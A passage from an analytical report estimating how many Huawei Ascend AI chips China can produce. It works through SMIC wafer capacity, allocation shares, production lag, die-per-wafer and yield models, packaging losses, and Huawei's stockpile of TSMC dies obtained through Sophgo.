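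The estimates cover different factories, which makes the disagreement worse. Nikkei's total covered China and SemiAnalysis's covered only SMIC, so Nikkei's should have been at least as large.

"Advanced" also has no fixed meaning. Tom's Hardware took the UBS figures to cover processes of 22 or 28 nm and below, and concluded that SMIC's 7 nm lines must process considerably fewer wafers than UBS's 30,000 to 50,000. That reading would bring UBS's estimate closer to Nikkei's. The quoted parts of the UBS note put "advanced" in quotation marks but don't define it.

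The UBS note also describes those numbers as "combined capacity expansion", so they could be either total capacity or the amounts added each year. If they are totals, capacity would have to roughly triple in 2027 to reach the target of 150,000 to 160,000, and the UBS estimate for 2026 is roughly in line with SemiAnalysis's. If they are additions, UBS expects new capacity of 80,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, on top of whatever existed before. That would put its estimate far above SemiAnalysis's, and another year of similar growth would be enough to reach the target. The second reading is slightly more plausible because it doesn't require capacity to triple in a year, but the first could still be right if the target is unrealistic.

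Factories linked to Huawei add to the confusion. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that one plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year and two more in 2026. The plants' ownership was unclear, and Huawei denied having plans for its own plants. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025) relayed the newspaper's main claim, that the three plants could surpass the current output of comparable lines at SMIC "once fully ramped". Two weeks later Patel and colleagues cited reporting that the plants' combined production could exceed SMIC's "by next year". If they meant the Financial Times article, they turned a statement about factories at full production into a forecast for 2026.

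Neither version gives a number of wafers, and later reports describe these factories as being at an early stage. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), one Huawei-linked company, PengXinWei, had become a base for research and pilot production, and another, Dongguan Guangmao, was aiming for processes more advanced than 10 nm. AllMind AI's *Hua Hong shares jump on report of 7 nm AI chip production* reports that Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, was running test production at 7 nm with Huawei's help and expected an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year. That is small compared with 60,000, but not compared with the number of wafers SMIC seems to use for Ascends.

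### How much of the capacity goes to AI

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, assumes that Huawei takes 75% of SMIC's advanced output and gives half of that to AI chips. With SemiAnalysis's capacity for 2026, the result is:

```
60,000 wafers × 12 months × 0.75 × 0.5 = 270,000 wafers a year
```

This comes to 22,500 wafers a month for Huawei's AI chips alone, or 37.5% of the advanced lines. Applying the same shares to Nikkei's figure gives fewer than 90,000 wafers a year.

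Public evidence for the 75% is indirect. The Financial Times called Huawei the largest customer for SMIC's 7 nm chips but did not give its share. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) lists Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin as users of N+2, the process Huawei also uses. TrendForce thought SMIC had limited room to expand because of restrictions on equipment and spare parts. If so, a new customer's wafers would have to come largely from existing customers' allocations.

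The investment bank JP Morgan expected the competition to change the split quickly. It estimated that Chinese factories would supply Huawei with 600,000 to 650,000 large dies in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. For Cambricon, it expected 25,000 to 30,000 large chips in 2025 and 300,000 to 350,000 in 2026. If each Cambricon chip counts as one die, Huawei's share of the two companies' total would fall from about 96% in 2025 to between 70% and 74% in 2026. The comparison with Grunewald's assumption is indirect because these figures leave out Huawei's phone processors, which would raise its share of all wafers, and every designer except Cambricon, which would lower it. Still, 75% looks reasonable for 2026, though it may be too high for later years.

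The second assumption, that half of Huawei's wafers go to AI, has less evidence to support it. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that SMIC was giving Ascend dies a relatively small share of its capacity, because smaller phone processors made better business sense while yields were poor. They thought this could change quickly. They also believed Huawei was still getting networking chips and data-centre processors from TSMC through shell companies, so SMIC did not have to make them.

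Morgan Stanley skipped both percentages and estimated the wafers directly. Zafar reported in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* that the bank expected SMIC to process 7,000 wafers a month for AI chips in 2025, mostly Ascends, and 18,000 at best by 2027. Zafar relied on a snippet of the bank's report on social media, so the bank's definitions are uncertain. These numbers are 16% and 23% of SMIC's advanced capacity, based on SemiAnalysis's capacity figures.

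JP Morgan's estimate implies still fewer wafers. Morgan Stanley expected a 30% yield in 2025, which would give about 24 good dies from the 80 on each wafer. If JP Morgan's estimate counts good dies, Huawei would have needed only 25,000 to 27,000 wafers that year.

| Basis | Wafers a month | Share of SMIC's advanced capacity | Wafers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| JP Morgan's die count for 2025, at 24 good dies a wafer | 2,100–2,300 | 5% of 45,000 | 25,000–27,000 |
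| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | 7,000 | 16% of 45,000 | 84,000 |
| Morgan Stanley, 2027, upper limit | 18,000 | 23% of 80,000 | 216,000 |
| Grunewald's shares, with capacity for 2026 | 22,500 | 38% of 60,000 | 270,000 |

Some of this spread comes from growth over time, but the two banks' estimates for 2025 alone differ by a factor of about three. Neither estimate required a figure for SMIC's total capacity. Morgan Stanley's 7,000 wafers would be 16% of SemiAnalysis's total or more than 35% of Nikkei's. An analyst who accepts a low total can still estimate a high number of Ascends by assuming they take up a larger share of it, so the share is of little use without the capacity figure.

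SemiAnalysis's own figure for the share looks much lower than Grunewald's. Patel and colleagues argued that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies by early 2026 with as little as a single-digit percentage of its capacity, but they didn't say over what period. A 9% share of 45,000 wafers a month is 48,600 wafers a year, with room for about 3.9 million dies, so SMIC could make a million good dies in a year with a 26% yield. At a 5% share, it would need a 46% yield. A single quarter would be too short, because even a 9% share has room for only 972,000 dies, including defective ones.

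SemiAnalysis used the single-digit share to show how little capacity would be enough to beat the US government's figure of 200,000 chips, not as a forecast. It forecast nearly 2.5 million SMIC dies in 2025, which would take about 6,500 wafers a month at a 40% yield. That is 14% of 45,000 wafers a month, close to Morgan Stanley's number. The two wafer estimates therefore agree fairly well for 2025, and both are well below Grunewald's 37.5%.

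### When the wafers become chips

The estimate of 270,000 wafers also depends on SMIC having run at 60,000 a month from the first day of 2026. SemiAnalysis gave 45,000 as the year-end rate for 2025 but did not say whether 60,000 was an average or a year-end rate. Epoch AI treated SemiAnalysis's capacity figures for memory as year-end rates. If the processor figures are also year-end rates and capacity grew steadily, SMIC averaged 52,500 wafers a month in 2026, and Grunewald's shares give about 236,000 wafers.

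JP Morgan estimated that SMIC takes about six months to process a wafer, and that packaging and module assembly take another two, so chips are finished about eight months after the wafer is started. TSMC typically needs 90 to 100 days for a 7 nm wafer and another 30 to 60 for advanced packaging, according to 3DTested. Multipatterning can't fully explain the difference, because TSMC's first 7 nm process also needed it and was much faster. The article suggests that SMIC may have fewer of the better scanners, slower tools or less automation.

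With an eight-month lag, the chips that Huawei finished in 2026 came from wafers that SMIC started between about May 2025 and April 2026. SMIC's capacity over those months averaged roughly 45,000 wafers a month according to SemiAnalysis's figures, or somewhat less if capacity grew quickly during 2025.

| Treatment of the 60,000 figure | Average wafers a month | Wafers for Huawei's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
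| In place all year, no lag | 60,000 | 270,000 |
| Reached at the end of 2026, no lag | 52,500 | 236,000 |
| Reached at the end of 2026, eight-month lag | about 45,000 | about 203,000 |

Timing alone can therefore reduce the result by a quarter. The lag matters because capacity was growing, and it would matter more if the FT was right about a doubling. With constant capacity it would have no effect, since each month's new wafers would replace those that had just left the factory. Using the five months that Epoch AI allows for memory wafers would make the reduction slightly smaller.

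The lag can push a new factory's first chips into the year after its first wafers. A Huawei-linked plant that started its first wafers in December 2025 would finish its first Ascends around August 2026, even if everything worked. Neither plants that started in the second half of 2026 nor Hua Hong's few thousand wafers would add to that year's chips. JP Morgan's numbers may need the same adjustment, because according to 3DTested they reflect production at the wafer stage. If the bank counts dies when the wafer starts, about two-thirds of its 2026 total would become finished chips in 2027.

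### "Millions of Ascend die per month"

About 80 dies of the Ascend 910 series fit on a wafer, so 20,000 wafers a month could produce at most about 1.6 million dies, even with no defects. At a 40% yield, they would produce about 640,000 good dies. Patel and colleagues therefore overstated output in the SemiAnalysis article when they wrote that at most 20,000 wafers a month of SMIC's capacity would produce "millions of Ascend die per month", a rate that would make the differences described above unimportant.

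SemiAnalysis probably meant millions a year when it wrote "millions per month". At a 40% yield, 20,000 wafers a month give 7.7 million good dies a year, and 3DTested repeats the claim as several million chips "annually". SemiAnalysis also says that all of SMIC's advanced capacity would give tens of millions of dies a year, which fits 45,000 wafers a month. Those wafers hold 43 million dies a year, of which about 17 million would be good at a 40% yield. "Millions per month" would require at least 24 million a year, which 20,000 wafers a month, less than half of that capacity, could not produce. With the smaller dies of the Ascend 950, 20,000 wafers could hold perhaps 2.7 million dies, but getting two million good ones a month would need a yield of about 75%.

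A related claim has the same problem. 3DTested says SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would get over 5 million 910B dies in the fourth quarter of 2026 if SMIC gave Ascend half of its output, even at a yield below 50%. Half of 60,000 wafers a month for three months is 90,000 wafers, which hold 7.2 million dies. At a yield below 50%, fewer than 3.6 million of them would work. Even at the 80,000 wafers a month forecast for 2027, the number of working dies would be below 4.8 million.

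SemiAnalysis's main forecast for 2026 is still feasible after the correction, because the chips it forecasts need only about 600,000 dies. The correction matters more for its estimate of output if memory were not a limit. That estimate is more than 5 million 910Cs, which would need over 10 million good dies. To make that many dies from 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC would need a yield of at least 52%. At a 40% yield, it would need about 26,000 wafers a month, more than Grunewald's shares allow.

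## Turn wafers into good dies: die size and yield

Published yields for Ascend dies range from 5% to 65%. A wafer with room for 80 dies would therefore give Huawei between four and 52 working dies, depending on which yield an analyst assumes. Analysts disagree much less about how many dies fit on a wafer, because that number follows from the size of the die and the shape of the wafer.

### How many dies fit on a wafer

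A common formula for gross dies uses only the diameter of the wafer, d, and the area of one die, S:

```
gross dies = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)
```

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second allows for the dies that the round edge cuts off, by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die. For a 300 mm wafer and a die of 665 square millimetres (mm²), the result is:

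```
70,686 ÷ 665 − 942.5 ÷ 36.5 = 106.3 − 25.8 = 80.5
```

The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm², and the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm², according to Epoch AI. The table also includes Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor for comparison.

| Die | Area | Gross dies | Gross dies without the outer 3 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 459 | 439 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 143 | 137 |
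| Ascend 910B or 910C | 665 mm² | 80 | 76 |

The last column corrects for edge exclusion, which the formula leaves out. Factories can't use the rim of a wafer, and Epoch AI excludes the outer 3 mm in its model of American chips. For the 910C's die, the correction is about 5%.

The area of the 910B die that SMIC makes is also slightly uncertain, because it isn't public. 3DTested thinks the die is probably larger than TSMC's version, at close to 700 mm². JP Morgan counts Huawei's output in "700 mm2-equivalent" dies, possibly for that reason. At 700 mm², 75 dies fit on a wafer. Neither correction matters much compared with the disagreement about yield.

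### From defects to yield

The simplest yield model assumes that fatal defects fall on the wafer at random and that a single one ruins a die. The share of dies with no defects is then:

```
Y = exp(−area × defect density)
```

Epoch AI used this relationship to show why large dies are hard for SMIC. It assumed that 70% of Kirin 9020 dies work and calculated that an 800 mm² die with the same defect density would have a yield of 12%. The same steps for a 665 mm² Ascend die, with areas in square centimetres, are:

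```
defect density = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 = 0.26 per cm²
Ascend yield   = exp(−6.65 × 0.26) = 0.18
```

A wafer would yield about 321 good phone processors or 14 good Ascend dies. This difference helps explain why SMIC gave most of its advanced capacity to smaller chips, an allocation reported by Patel and colleagues.

The 18% Ascend yield is close to the 20% in several press reports, but it doesn't confirm them, because Epoch chose the 70% phone-die yield for illustration. The result is also very sensitive to that choice. An Ascend die has 4.85 times the area of the phone die, so the model raises the phone die's yield to the power of 4.85. A phone-die yield of 83% would give an Ascend yield of 40%.

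Real defects also tend to cluster, for example along a scratch, so more of them land on dies that are already ruined and more of the other dies stay intact. The negative binomial model, Y = (1 + AD/α)^−α, is a common way to allow for this. Y is the yield, A is the die area, D is the defect density, and a smaller α means stronger clustering. With α set to 2 and the phone yield still at 70%, the Ascend yield rises from 18% to 26%.

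A defect doesn't always ruin an AI processor. The die contains many copies of the same computing core, so a manufacturer can switch off a faulty core and sell the chip as a slightly slower one. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that Huawei reduced the number of active AI cores between the original 910 and the 910B, and thought the likely reason was poor yields or limited capacity at SMIC.

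Switching off defective cores could double the usable yield. In the Kirin example, an Ascend die has 1.73 defects on average, so 18% of dies have none and 31% have exactly one. If Huawei could sell half of the dies with one defect, the usable yield would be 33%. A published yield is therefore ambiguous without a definition of a good die. Shilov noted in *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* that the first report of a 20% yield left it unclear whether the other four dies in five were useless or had defects that Huawei could work around.

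### Where the published yields come from

That first report came from ChosunBiz, a South Korean business outlet, in June 2024. It put the 910B's yield at around 20% after more than half a year of mass production, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Faces Production Challenges with 20% Yield Rate for AI Chip* (2024). The yield was low partly because foreign suppliers worried about US sanctions were reluctant to service machines in China, so the machines failed more often.

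Reuters reported the same number for the 910C in November 2024, citing a person "briefed on the results" (reprinted in Taipei Times, 2024). No published figure is closer to a measurement.

In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield "close to 40 per cent" for Huawei's latest AI chips, up from 20% about a year earlier. According to Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C chip reportedly achieves yield rates equal to NVIDIA H100*, the newspaper cited two people with knowledge of the matter. TrendForce noted that Huawei was aiming for 60%, which the newspaper described as standard for similar chips.

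Within weeks, CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* contradicted this, citing unnamed industry sources who said that SMIC's yields for advanced chips were still about 20% because it lacked equipment. Fortune (2025) reported both claims and noted that 40% was supposed to be enough for Huawei to make a profit.

The two figures could both be true if the 20% counts only dies with no defects and the 40% also counts dies sold with a defective core switched off. When 20% of dies have no defects, the random-defect model predicts that another 32% have exactly one, and Huawei would reach 40% by selling about three in five of those. Alternatively, CSIS's sources may have been repeating an old number, or the newspaper's sources may have been optimistic, and no public evidence shows which explanation is right.

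Two banks estimated the yield at 30%, halfway between the press figures. According to Zafar, Morgan Stanley's estimate was for the 910B in 2025, and the bank expected 70% by 2027. Mizuho's estimate was for the foundry rather than a specific chip. Its analyst wrote that "yields at key foundry SMIC remain fairly low, we estimate ~30%", as quoted in Wccftech's *Mizuho* article. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) later presented this figure as the yield of the 910C.

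The lowest figure is in IFP's October 2025 paper, which gave a range of 5% to 20% for Ascend chips and used the midpoint, 12.5%. IFP attributed the range to two reports it did not name in the text. The 20% matches the figures from Reuters and CSIS, but the 5% has no obvious match in other coverage. IFP also left out the 40% figure, which was eight months old by then. A low yield supported the paper's argument that China could not make AI chips at scale.

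Erich Grunewald, whose wafer shares give the high estimate of 270,000 wafers a year, uses a yield of about 47%, the average of 35%, 40% and 65%. The 40% matches the Financial Times's figure, but the other two are harder to trace. Without the 65%, the average would be 37.5%.

A rumour in July 2025 put yields on SMIC's 5 nm process between 60% and 70%, but it did not mention Ascend dies. It came from an anonymous account on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and another leaker's source called it invented, according to Wccftech's *SMIC 5nm yields between 60 and 70 percent claims tipster*. There is no evidence that Grunewald used it.

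| First source | Yield | Chip or process | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChosunBiz, June 2024, in TrendForce | about 20% | 910B | Press report |
| Reuters, November 2024, in Taipei Times | about 20% | 910C | One person briefed on the results |
| Financial Times, February 2025, in Wccftech | close to 40% | Huawei's latest AI chips | Two people with knowledge |
| CSIS, March 2025 | about 20% | SMIC's advanced chips | Unnamed industry sources |
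| Mizuho, 2025, in Wccftech | about 30% | SMIC as a whole | Analyst's estimate |
| Morgan Stanley, 2025, in Zafar | 30% in 2025, 70% by 2027 | 910B | Bank's estimate and forecast |
| Weibo account, July 2025, in Wccftech | 60–70% | SMIC's 5 nm process | Disputed rumour |
| IFP, October 2025 | 5–20%, midpoint 12.5% | Ascend chips | Two unnamed reports |
| Grunewald | 35%, 40% and 65%, average 47% | Ascend dies | Average of three figures |

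The table omits Patel and colleagues because they give no yield figure in their text. They call their assumed yield conservative and say it is lower than the yields of TSMC, Intel and Samsung. Their other forecasts imply a rough minimum. SemiAnalysis expected up to 1.2 million 910B dies in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and its baseline scenario needed at most 20,000 wafers a month. Three months of wafers at that rate would hold 4.8 million dies, so the assumed yield must have been at least 25% if all 1.2 million dies were to come from SMIC.

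The best-supported yield for the 910-series dies that SMIC made in 2025 is between 20% and 40%. The extremes, 5% and 65%, are possible but have little evidence to support them. In the random-defect model, a 65% yield for Ascend dies implies that about 92% of Kirin phone dies work, which would be impressive for a factory short of equipment and service. A 5% Ascend yield implies that about 54% of the Kirin dies work. None of these figures is for the 950's die, so estimates for 2026 have to be extrapolated from an older chip made on an older process.

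### Die yield or packaging yield

Most of the published yield figures don't specify whether they include packaging losses. Mizuho's and CSIS's figures are for SMIC, which makes the dies, so they probably refer to die yield. The Financial Times defined its figure as the percentage of functional chips from Huawei's production line, which could include assembly.

Reuters' 20% figure is the hardest to interpret, because it refers to a chip with two dies. If it is the die yield, a wafer gives 16 good dies. If it covers both manufacturing and packaging, and packaging succeeds 80% of the time, as Epoch AI assumes, the die yield is 25% and a wafer gives 20. If Huawei instead joined untested dies in pairs and 20% of the pairs worked, the die yield would be about 45%, before counting any packaging losses. This last case is unlikely, because chipmakers normally test dies before packaging them with expensive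 memory.

An analyst who mistakes a combined yield, which already includes packaging losses, for a die yield will deduct those losses twice. With a packaging yield of 80%, this makes the estimate 20% too low when die supply limits output.

The teardowns that IFP cited had all found TSMC dies, so a figure for finished 910Cs in early 2025 could partly measure how well Huawei assembled those dies, which would be weak evidence about SMIC.

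### What a smaller die changes

By moving from 665 mm² dies to 400 mm² dies, Huawei gets both more dies on each wafer and a higher yield. Starting from a 40% yield for the larger die, the calculation is:

```
defect density      = −ln(0.40) ÷ 6.65 = 0.138 per cm²
yield at 400 mm²    = exp(−4.00 × 0.138) = 0.576
good 665 mm² dies   = 80 × 0.40 = 32
good 400 mm² dies   = 143 × 0.576 = 82
```

Each chip uses two dies, so the wafer provides enough good dies for 16 910Cs or 41 Ascend 950s. Defect clustering hardly affects this result. With the clustering parameter α set to 2, the smaller die's yield is 55% and the wafer gives about 79 good dies.

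Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason for the smaller die, because the 950 depends much more on SMIC than the 910C did. TechInsights concluded that smaller dies with advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes, but its public summary doesn't include a yield figure.

The gain in computing hardware is smaller, because a 400 mm² die has only 60% of the area of a 665 mm² die. The 82 small dies contain about 32,800 mm² of working silicon, compared with 21,300 mm² in the 32 large ones, so the number of dies rises by 156% but the area of working silicon rises by only 54%.

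The newer process makes up some of the difference by packing transistors more tightly. IFP uses 89 million transistors per square millimetre for SMIC's 7 nm process, while Epoch AI gives 113 million for N+3, which SMIC uses for the 950. At those densities, a 950 die has about three-quarters as many transistors as a 910C die made by SMIC, and the wafer provides nearly twice as many working transistors as before.

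All of this assumes that N+3 has the same defect density as N+2. N+3's may well be higher, because it needs more patterning steps and SMIC has had less time to refine it. If the defect density were 1.8 times as high, the advantage in working silicon would disappear. At 2.7 times, a wafer would give no more good dies than with the larger design.

Huawei may not be able to keep its dies small. Its roadmap calls for the Ascend 970, due in 2028, to have four times the performance of the 950, but Epoch AI expects the next process to increase transistor density by only 20%. Most of the improvement would have to come from larger dies, more dies in each package, or both. Larger dies would lower the yield again, and more dies in each package would mean fewer chips from each wafer.

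### How far yield moves the count

Raising the yield from 5% to 65% multiplies the output of good dies by 13. The table applies the published yields to Grunewald's 270,000 wafers, at 80 gross dies per wafer. The last column assumes enough HBM for only 300,000 910Cs, the top of the SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026, and no packaging losses.

| Die yield | Good dies | Pairs for 910Cs | Finished 910Cs |
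|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 million | 540,000 | 300,000 |
| 12.5% | 2.7 million | 1.35 million | 300,000 |
| 20% | 4.3 million | 2.2 million | 300,000 |
| 40% | 8.6 million | 4.3 million | 300,000 |
| 65% | 14.0 million | 7.0 million | 300,000 |

Even the lowest yield supplies more pairs than the memory can use.

Yield starts to matter when SMIC uses fewer wafers. Those 300,000 chips need 600,000 good dies, or 18,750 wafers at a 40% yield, 37,500 at 20% and 150,000 at 5%. With the 84,000 wafers a year that Morgan Stanley expected in 2025, dies would be the limit on output only if the yield were below about 9%, and the only published yield that low is 5%.

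Yield has its full effect in comparisons that stop at processor dies. IFP put the American and allied lead in advanced capacity at 35 to 38 times, and also adjusted that figure for yield. Yields of 60% for American chips and 12.5% for Chinese ones raised the lead to about 170 to 180 times. With a Chinese yield of 40%, the same calculation gives 53 to 57 times.

Patel and colleagues wrote of SMIC's yield that "every percentage counts", but they also concluded that memory would limit Huawei's output. Both can be true if a higher yield increases the output of other chips. Raising the yield from 30% to 40% would let SMIC make the same number of Ascend dies from a quarter fewer wafers, and it could use the wafers it saved for phone processors or Cambricon's chips.

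## Account for the dies made in Taiwan

SMIC's yield matters only for the dies that SMIC makes. Huawei also had a large stock of finished Ascend dies from TSMC, perhaps enough for every Ascend it shipped in 2024 and 2025. When memory is scarce, these dies mainly affect how many of Huawei's chips count as Chinese-made, rather than how many it can finish. For 2025, the Chinese-made count could be zero or several hundred thousand.

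### How Huawei got the dies

Two unnamed people told Reuters, which TechSpot cites, that after US sanctions cut Huawei off from TSMC, Huawei gave its chip designs to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which took them to TSMC. *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*, from Tom's Hardware, describes Sophgo as an ally of Bitmain, which supplies cryptocurrency-mining hardware, so an order for advanced chips from Sophgo may not have looked strange. Epoch AI dates the purchases to 2024, while McGuire says TSMC made the dies in both 2023 and 2024.

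The arrangement came to light in October 2024 after TechInsights bought a Huawei accelerator card, the Atlas 300T A2. Its engineers sanded down the card's 910B processor and found TSMC technology inside, according to heise online's *Surprise*. TSMC then stopped shipping to Sophgo, and the United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, according to Verdict.

The Commerce Department also investigated TSMC. The South China Morning Post reported that two people familiar with the matter had told Reuters that the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B, and that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the case. Export rules allow a penalty of up to twice the value of the unauthorised transaction. As of April 2025, the department had taken no official action, according to Tom's Hardware. It normally begins by sending the company a proposed charging letter, which lists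 the violations and explains the fine. The company then has 30 days to respond.

Some accounts treat the fine as a fact. Patel and colleagues wrote that month that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", and Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* said in October that the company "got fined" that amount. An announcement by BIS (2026) shows that both were wrong. On 12 February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for illegal exports to China, which BIS called its second-highest penalty ever. The hard-drive maker Seagate had already agreed to a $300 million penalty in 2023 for shipments to Huawei, according to BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*. If TSMC had also paid $1 billion, the Applied Materials penalty would have been the third-highest. The announcement doesn't rule out a much smaller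 penalty for TSMC, or a later one.

BIS has since tried to close the route that Sophgo used. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) describes a November rule that no longer lets chip factories judge a design's performance from their customer's specifications. The rule may stop Huawei from getting more dies this way, but it came two years too late to affect the stockpile.

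### How many dies there were

SemiAnalysis published the highest count, more than 2.9 million dies. Government sources told CSIS the total was more than 2 million. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since 2.9 million is also more than 2 million, but an analyst who treats 2 million as the total will get very different results from one who uses 2.9 million.

The value of the order gives a rough check. Patel and colleagues put it at about $500 million of 7 nm wafers, and Epoch AI gives the same amount. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but suppose it charged $10,000 a wafer:

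```
$500 million ÷ $10,000      = 50,000 wafers
50,000 wafers × 80 dies     = 4.0 million gross dies
2.9 million ÷ 4.0 million   = 72.5% yield
2.0 million ÷ 4.0 million   = 50% yield
```

A yield of 72.5% is plausible for TSMC. IFP thought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which have even larger dies and also come from TSMC, probably yielded 60 to 80%. At $12,000 a wafer, 2.9 million good dies would require a yield of 87%, which is harder to believe. The money is therefore consistent with the SemiAnalysis count only if the wafers were fairly cheap.

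The $500 million may not be independent of the reported fine. The maximum penalty is twice the transaction value, which for $500 million is exactly $1 billion, and Tom's Hardware remarked that the fine seemed to reveal how many chips Huawei had obtained. Patel and colleagues published their figure in the same month as the Reuters report, and could have had their own source or halved the fine. (They described the fine as twice what TSMC had "profited", but the legal limit depends on the value of the sale, which would have been larger than TSMC's profit.) The number of dies could also be too low. Patel and colleagues mentioned a rumour that Huawei was still getting TSMC wafers through another company, though they couldn't verify it.

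### What the teardowns found

TechInsights has opened both of the main Ascend chips. It analysed the 910B in 2024 and announced on 25 August 2025 that it had received a 910C and completed its first analyses (TechInsights, 2025). The results became public in October. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in "multiple samples" of the 910C, along with an older generation of Korean memory. Patel and colleagues had made a broader claim in April 2025, before the 910C results were public, writing that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs and that every one contained TSMC dies.

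This proves that Huawei used TSMC dies in its leading chip, but it is weak evidence of how often. If half of all 910Cs contained SMIC dies, three chips picked at random would still all contain TSMC dies one time in eight. Even if TechInsights had opened ten and found TSMC dies in all of them, the result would not be very surprising if about a quarter of all 910Cs contained SMIC dies. A quarter of the 653,000 910Cs that SemiAnalysis expected for 2025 is about 160,000 chips.

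The samples weren't random either. Chips bought together may come from the same production batch, in which case ten of them are hardly better evidence than one. Bloomberg did not say how many samples there were and wrote only that "at least some" of the processors contained the foreign parts.

Timing weakens the evidence further. JP Morgan estimated that SMIC and the packaging companies need eight months to turn a new wafer into a finished chip. If so, a chip that TechInsights had by late August 2025 could not contain a die from a wafer that SMIC started in 2025. TSMC said, in a response quoted by Notebookcheck, that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that production and sales of it had stopped since then.

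The photographs in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* are also weak evidence of where the 910B was made. The article compares the original TSMC-made Ascend 910 with a 910B "allegedly" made by SMIC. The 910B has fewer cores and a visibly different layout. The new layout shows that Huawei redesigned the chip, but it doesn't identify the factory, and the 910B that TechInsights opened came from TSMC.

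### Whether the stockpile could have covered two years of chips

The SemiAnalysis shipment figures can be converted into dies and compared with the stockpile. For 2024, Patel and colleagues said only that the majority of the 507,000 units were 910Bs, so the number of dies lies between two limits:

```
2025:    653,000 × 2 + 152,000         = 1,458,000 dies
2024:    507,000 × 1                   =   507,000 dies (all 910Bs)
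   or    253,500 × 1 + 253,500 × 2     =   760,500 dies (half 910Cs)
total:   1,965,000 to 2,218,500 dies
```

Huawei needed more dies than this, because some were lost when packages failed. If 80% of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes, each finished 910C uses up an average of 2.5 dies. The table compares the totals with a stockpile of 2.9 million dies and with one of 2 million, the minimum implied by CSIS's sources.

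| Packaging yield | Dies needed for 2024 and 2025 | With 2.9 million dies | With 2 million dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.97–2.22 million | 680,000–940,000 left | between 220,000 short and 40,000 left |
| 90% | 2.18–2.47 million | 440,000–720,000 left | 180,000–470,000 short |
| 80% | 2.46–2.77 million | 130,000–440,000 left | 460,000–770,000 short |
| 70% | 2.81–3.17 million | between 270,000 short and 90,000 left | 810,000–1,170,000 short |

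Even with a packaging yield of 80%, a stockpile of 2.9 million dies would have been enough for every chip SemiAnalysis counted in both years, so the shipment totals aren't proof that SMIC supplied any of the dies. This holds unless the packaging yield was below about 77%, or below 68% if all of the 2024 chips were 910Bs.

A stockpile of 2 million dies would reverse the result at any realistic packaging yield. Assuming that Huawei had no other source, SMIC would then have had to supply at least 180,000 dies at a packaging yield of 90%, or at least 460,000 at 80%. This doesn't prove that SMIC supplied any, because CSIS's sources said "more than" 2 million. But if the SemiAnalysis shipment figures are right and the stockpile was close to 2 million, SMIC must have made some of the dies, whatever the teardowns found.

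### Whether to count them, and how fast they ran out

An estimate of the computing power that Huawei can sell should include the TSMC dies, but an estimate of what China can manufacture should not. Subtracting the TSMC dies from the first estimate doesn't give the second, because nobody outside Huawei knows which dies went into which chips. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make nearly 2.5 million Ascend dies in 2025, more than enough for all 805,000 of that year's chips. Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies could also have covered them all. On these figures, anywhere from zero to 805,000 of the 2025 Ascends could have had Chinese-made processor dies.

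Analysts who estimate output over several years also have to avoid counting the stockpile more than once. With a packaging yield of 80%, 2.9 million dies are enough for 1.16 million 910Cs in total. If an analyst counts some of those chips in the figure for 2025, only the rest can be counted in the figure for 2026.

In April 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that the stockpile was enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs across 2024 and 2025. Those chips need exactly 2.9 million dies, so the calculation allows nothing for losses in assembly. In September, Patel and colleagues expected the dies to run out within nine months, which means by about June 2026.

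The June date fits their shipment figures well if Huawei used almost only TSMC dies. With a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei would have entered 2026 with 130,000 to 440,000 dies left. Patel and colleagues expected it to finish 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs that year, which would use 625,000 to 750,000 dies. At that rate, the leftover dies would have lasted two to eight and a half months.

If SMIC's dies had gone into a large share of the chips, the TSMC dies would have lasted well beyond June. Patel and colleagues could still be right about both SMIC's output and the date if Huawei used its TSMC dies first and stored the ones from SMIC. They said a memory shortage would keep some of SMIC's dies from becoming finished chips in 2025. If Huawei stored SMIC's dies, SMIC could have made many Ascend dies and teardowns would still have found only TSMC's.

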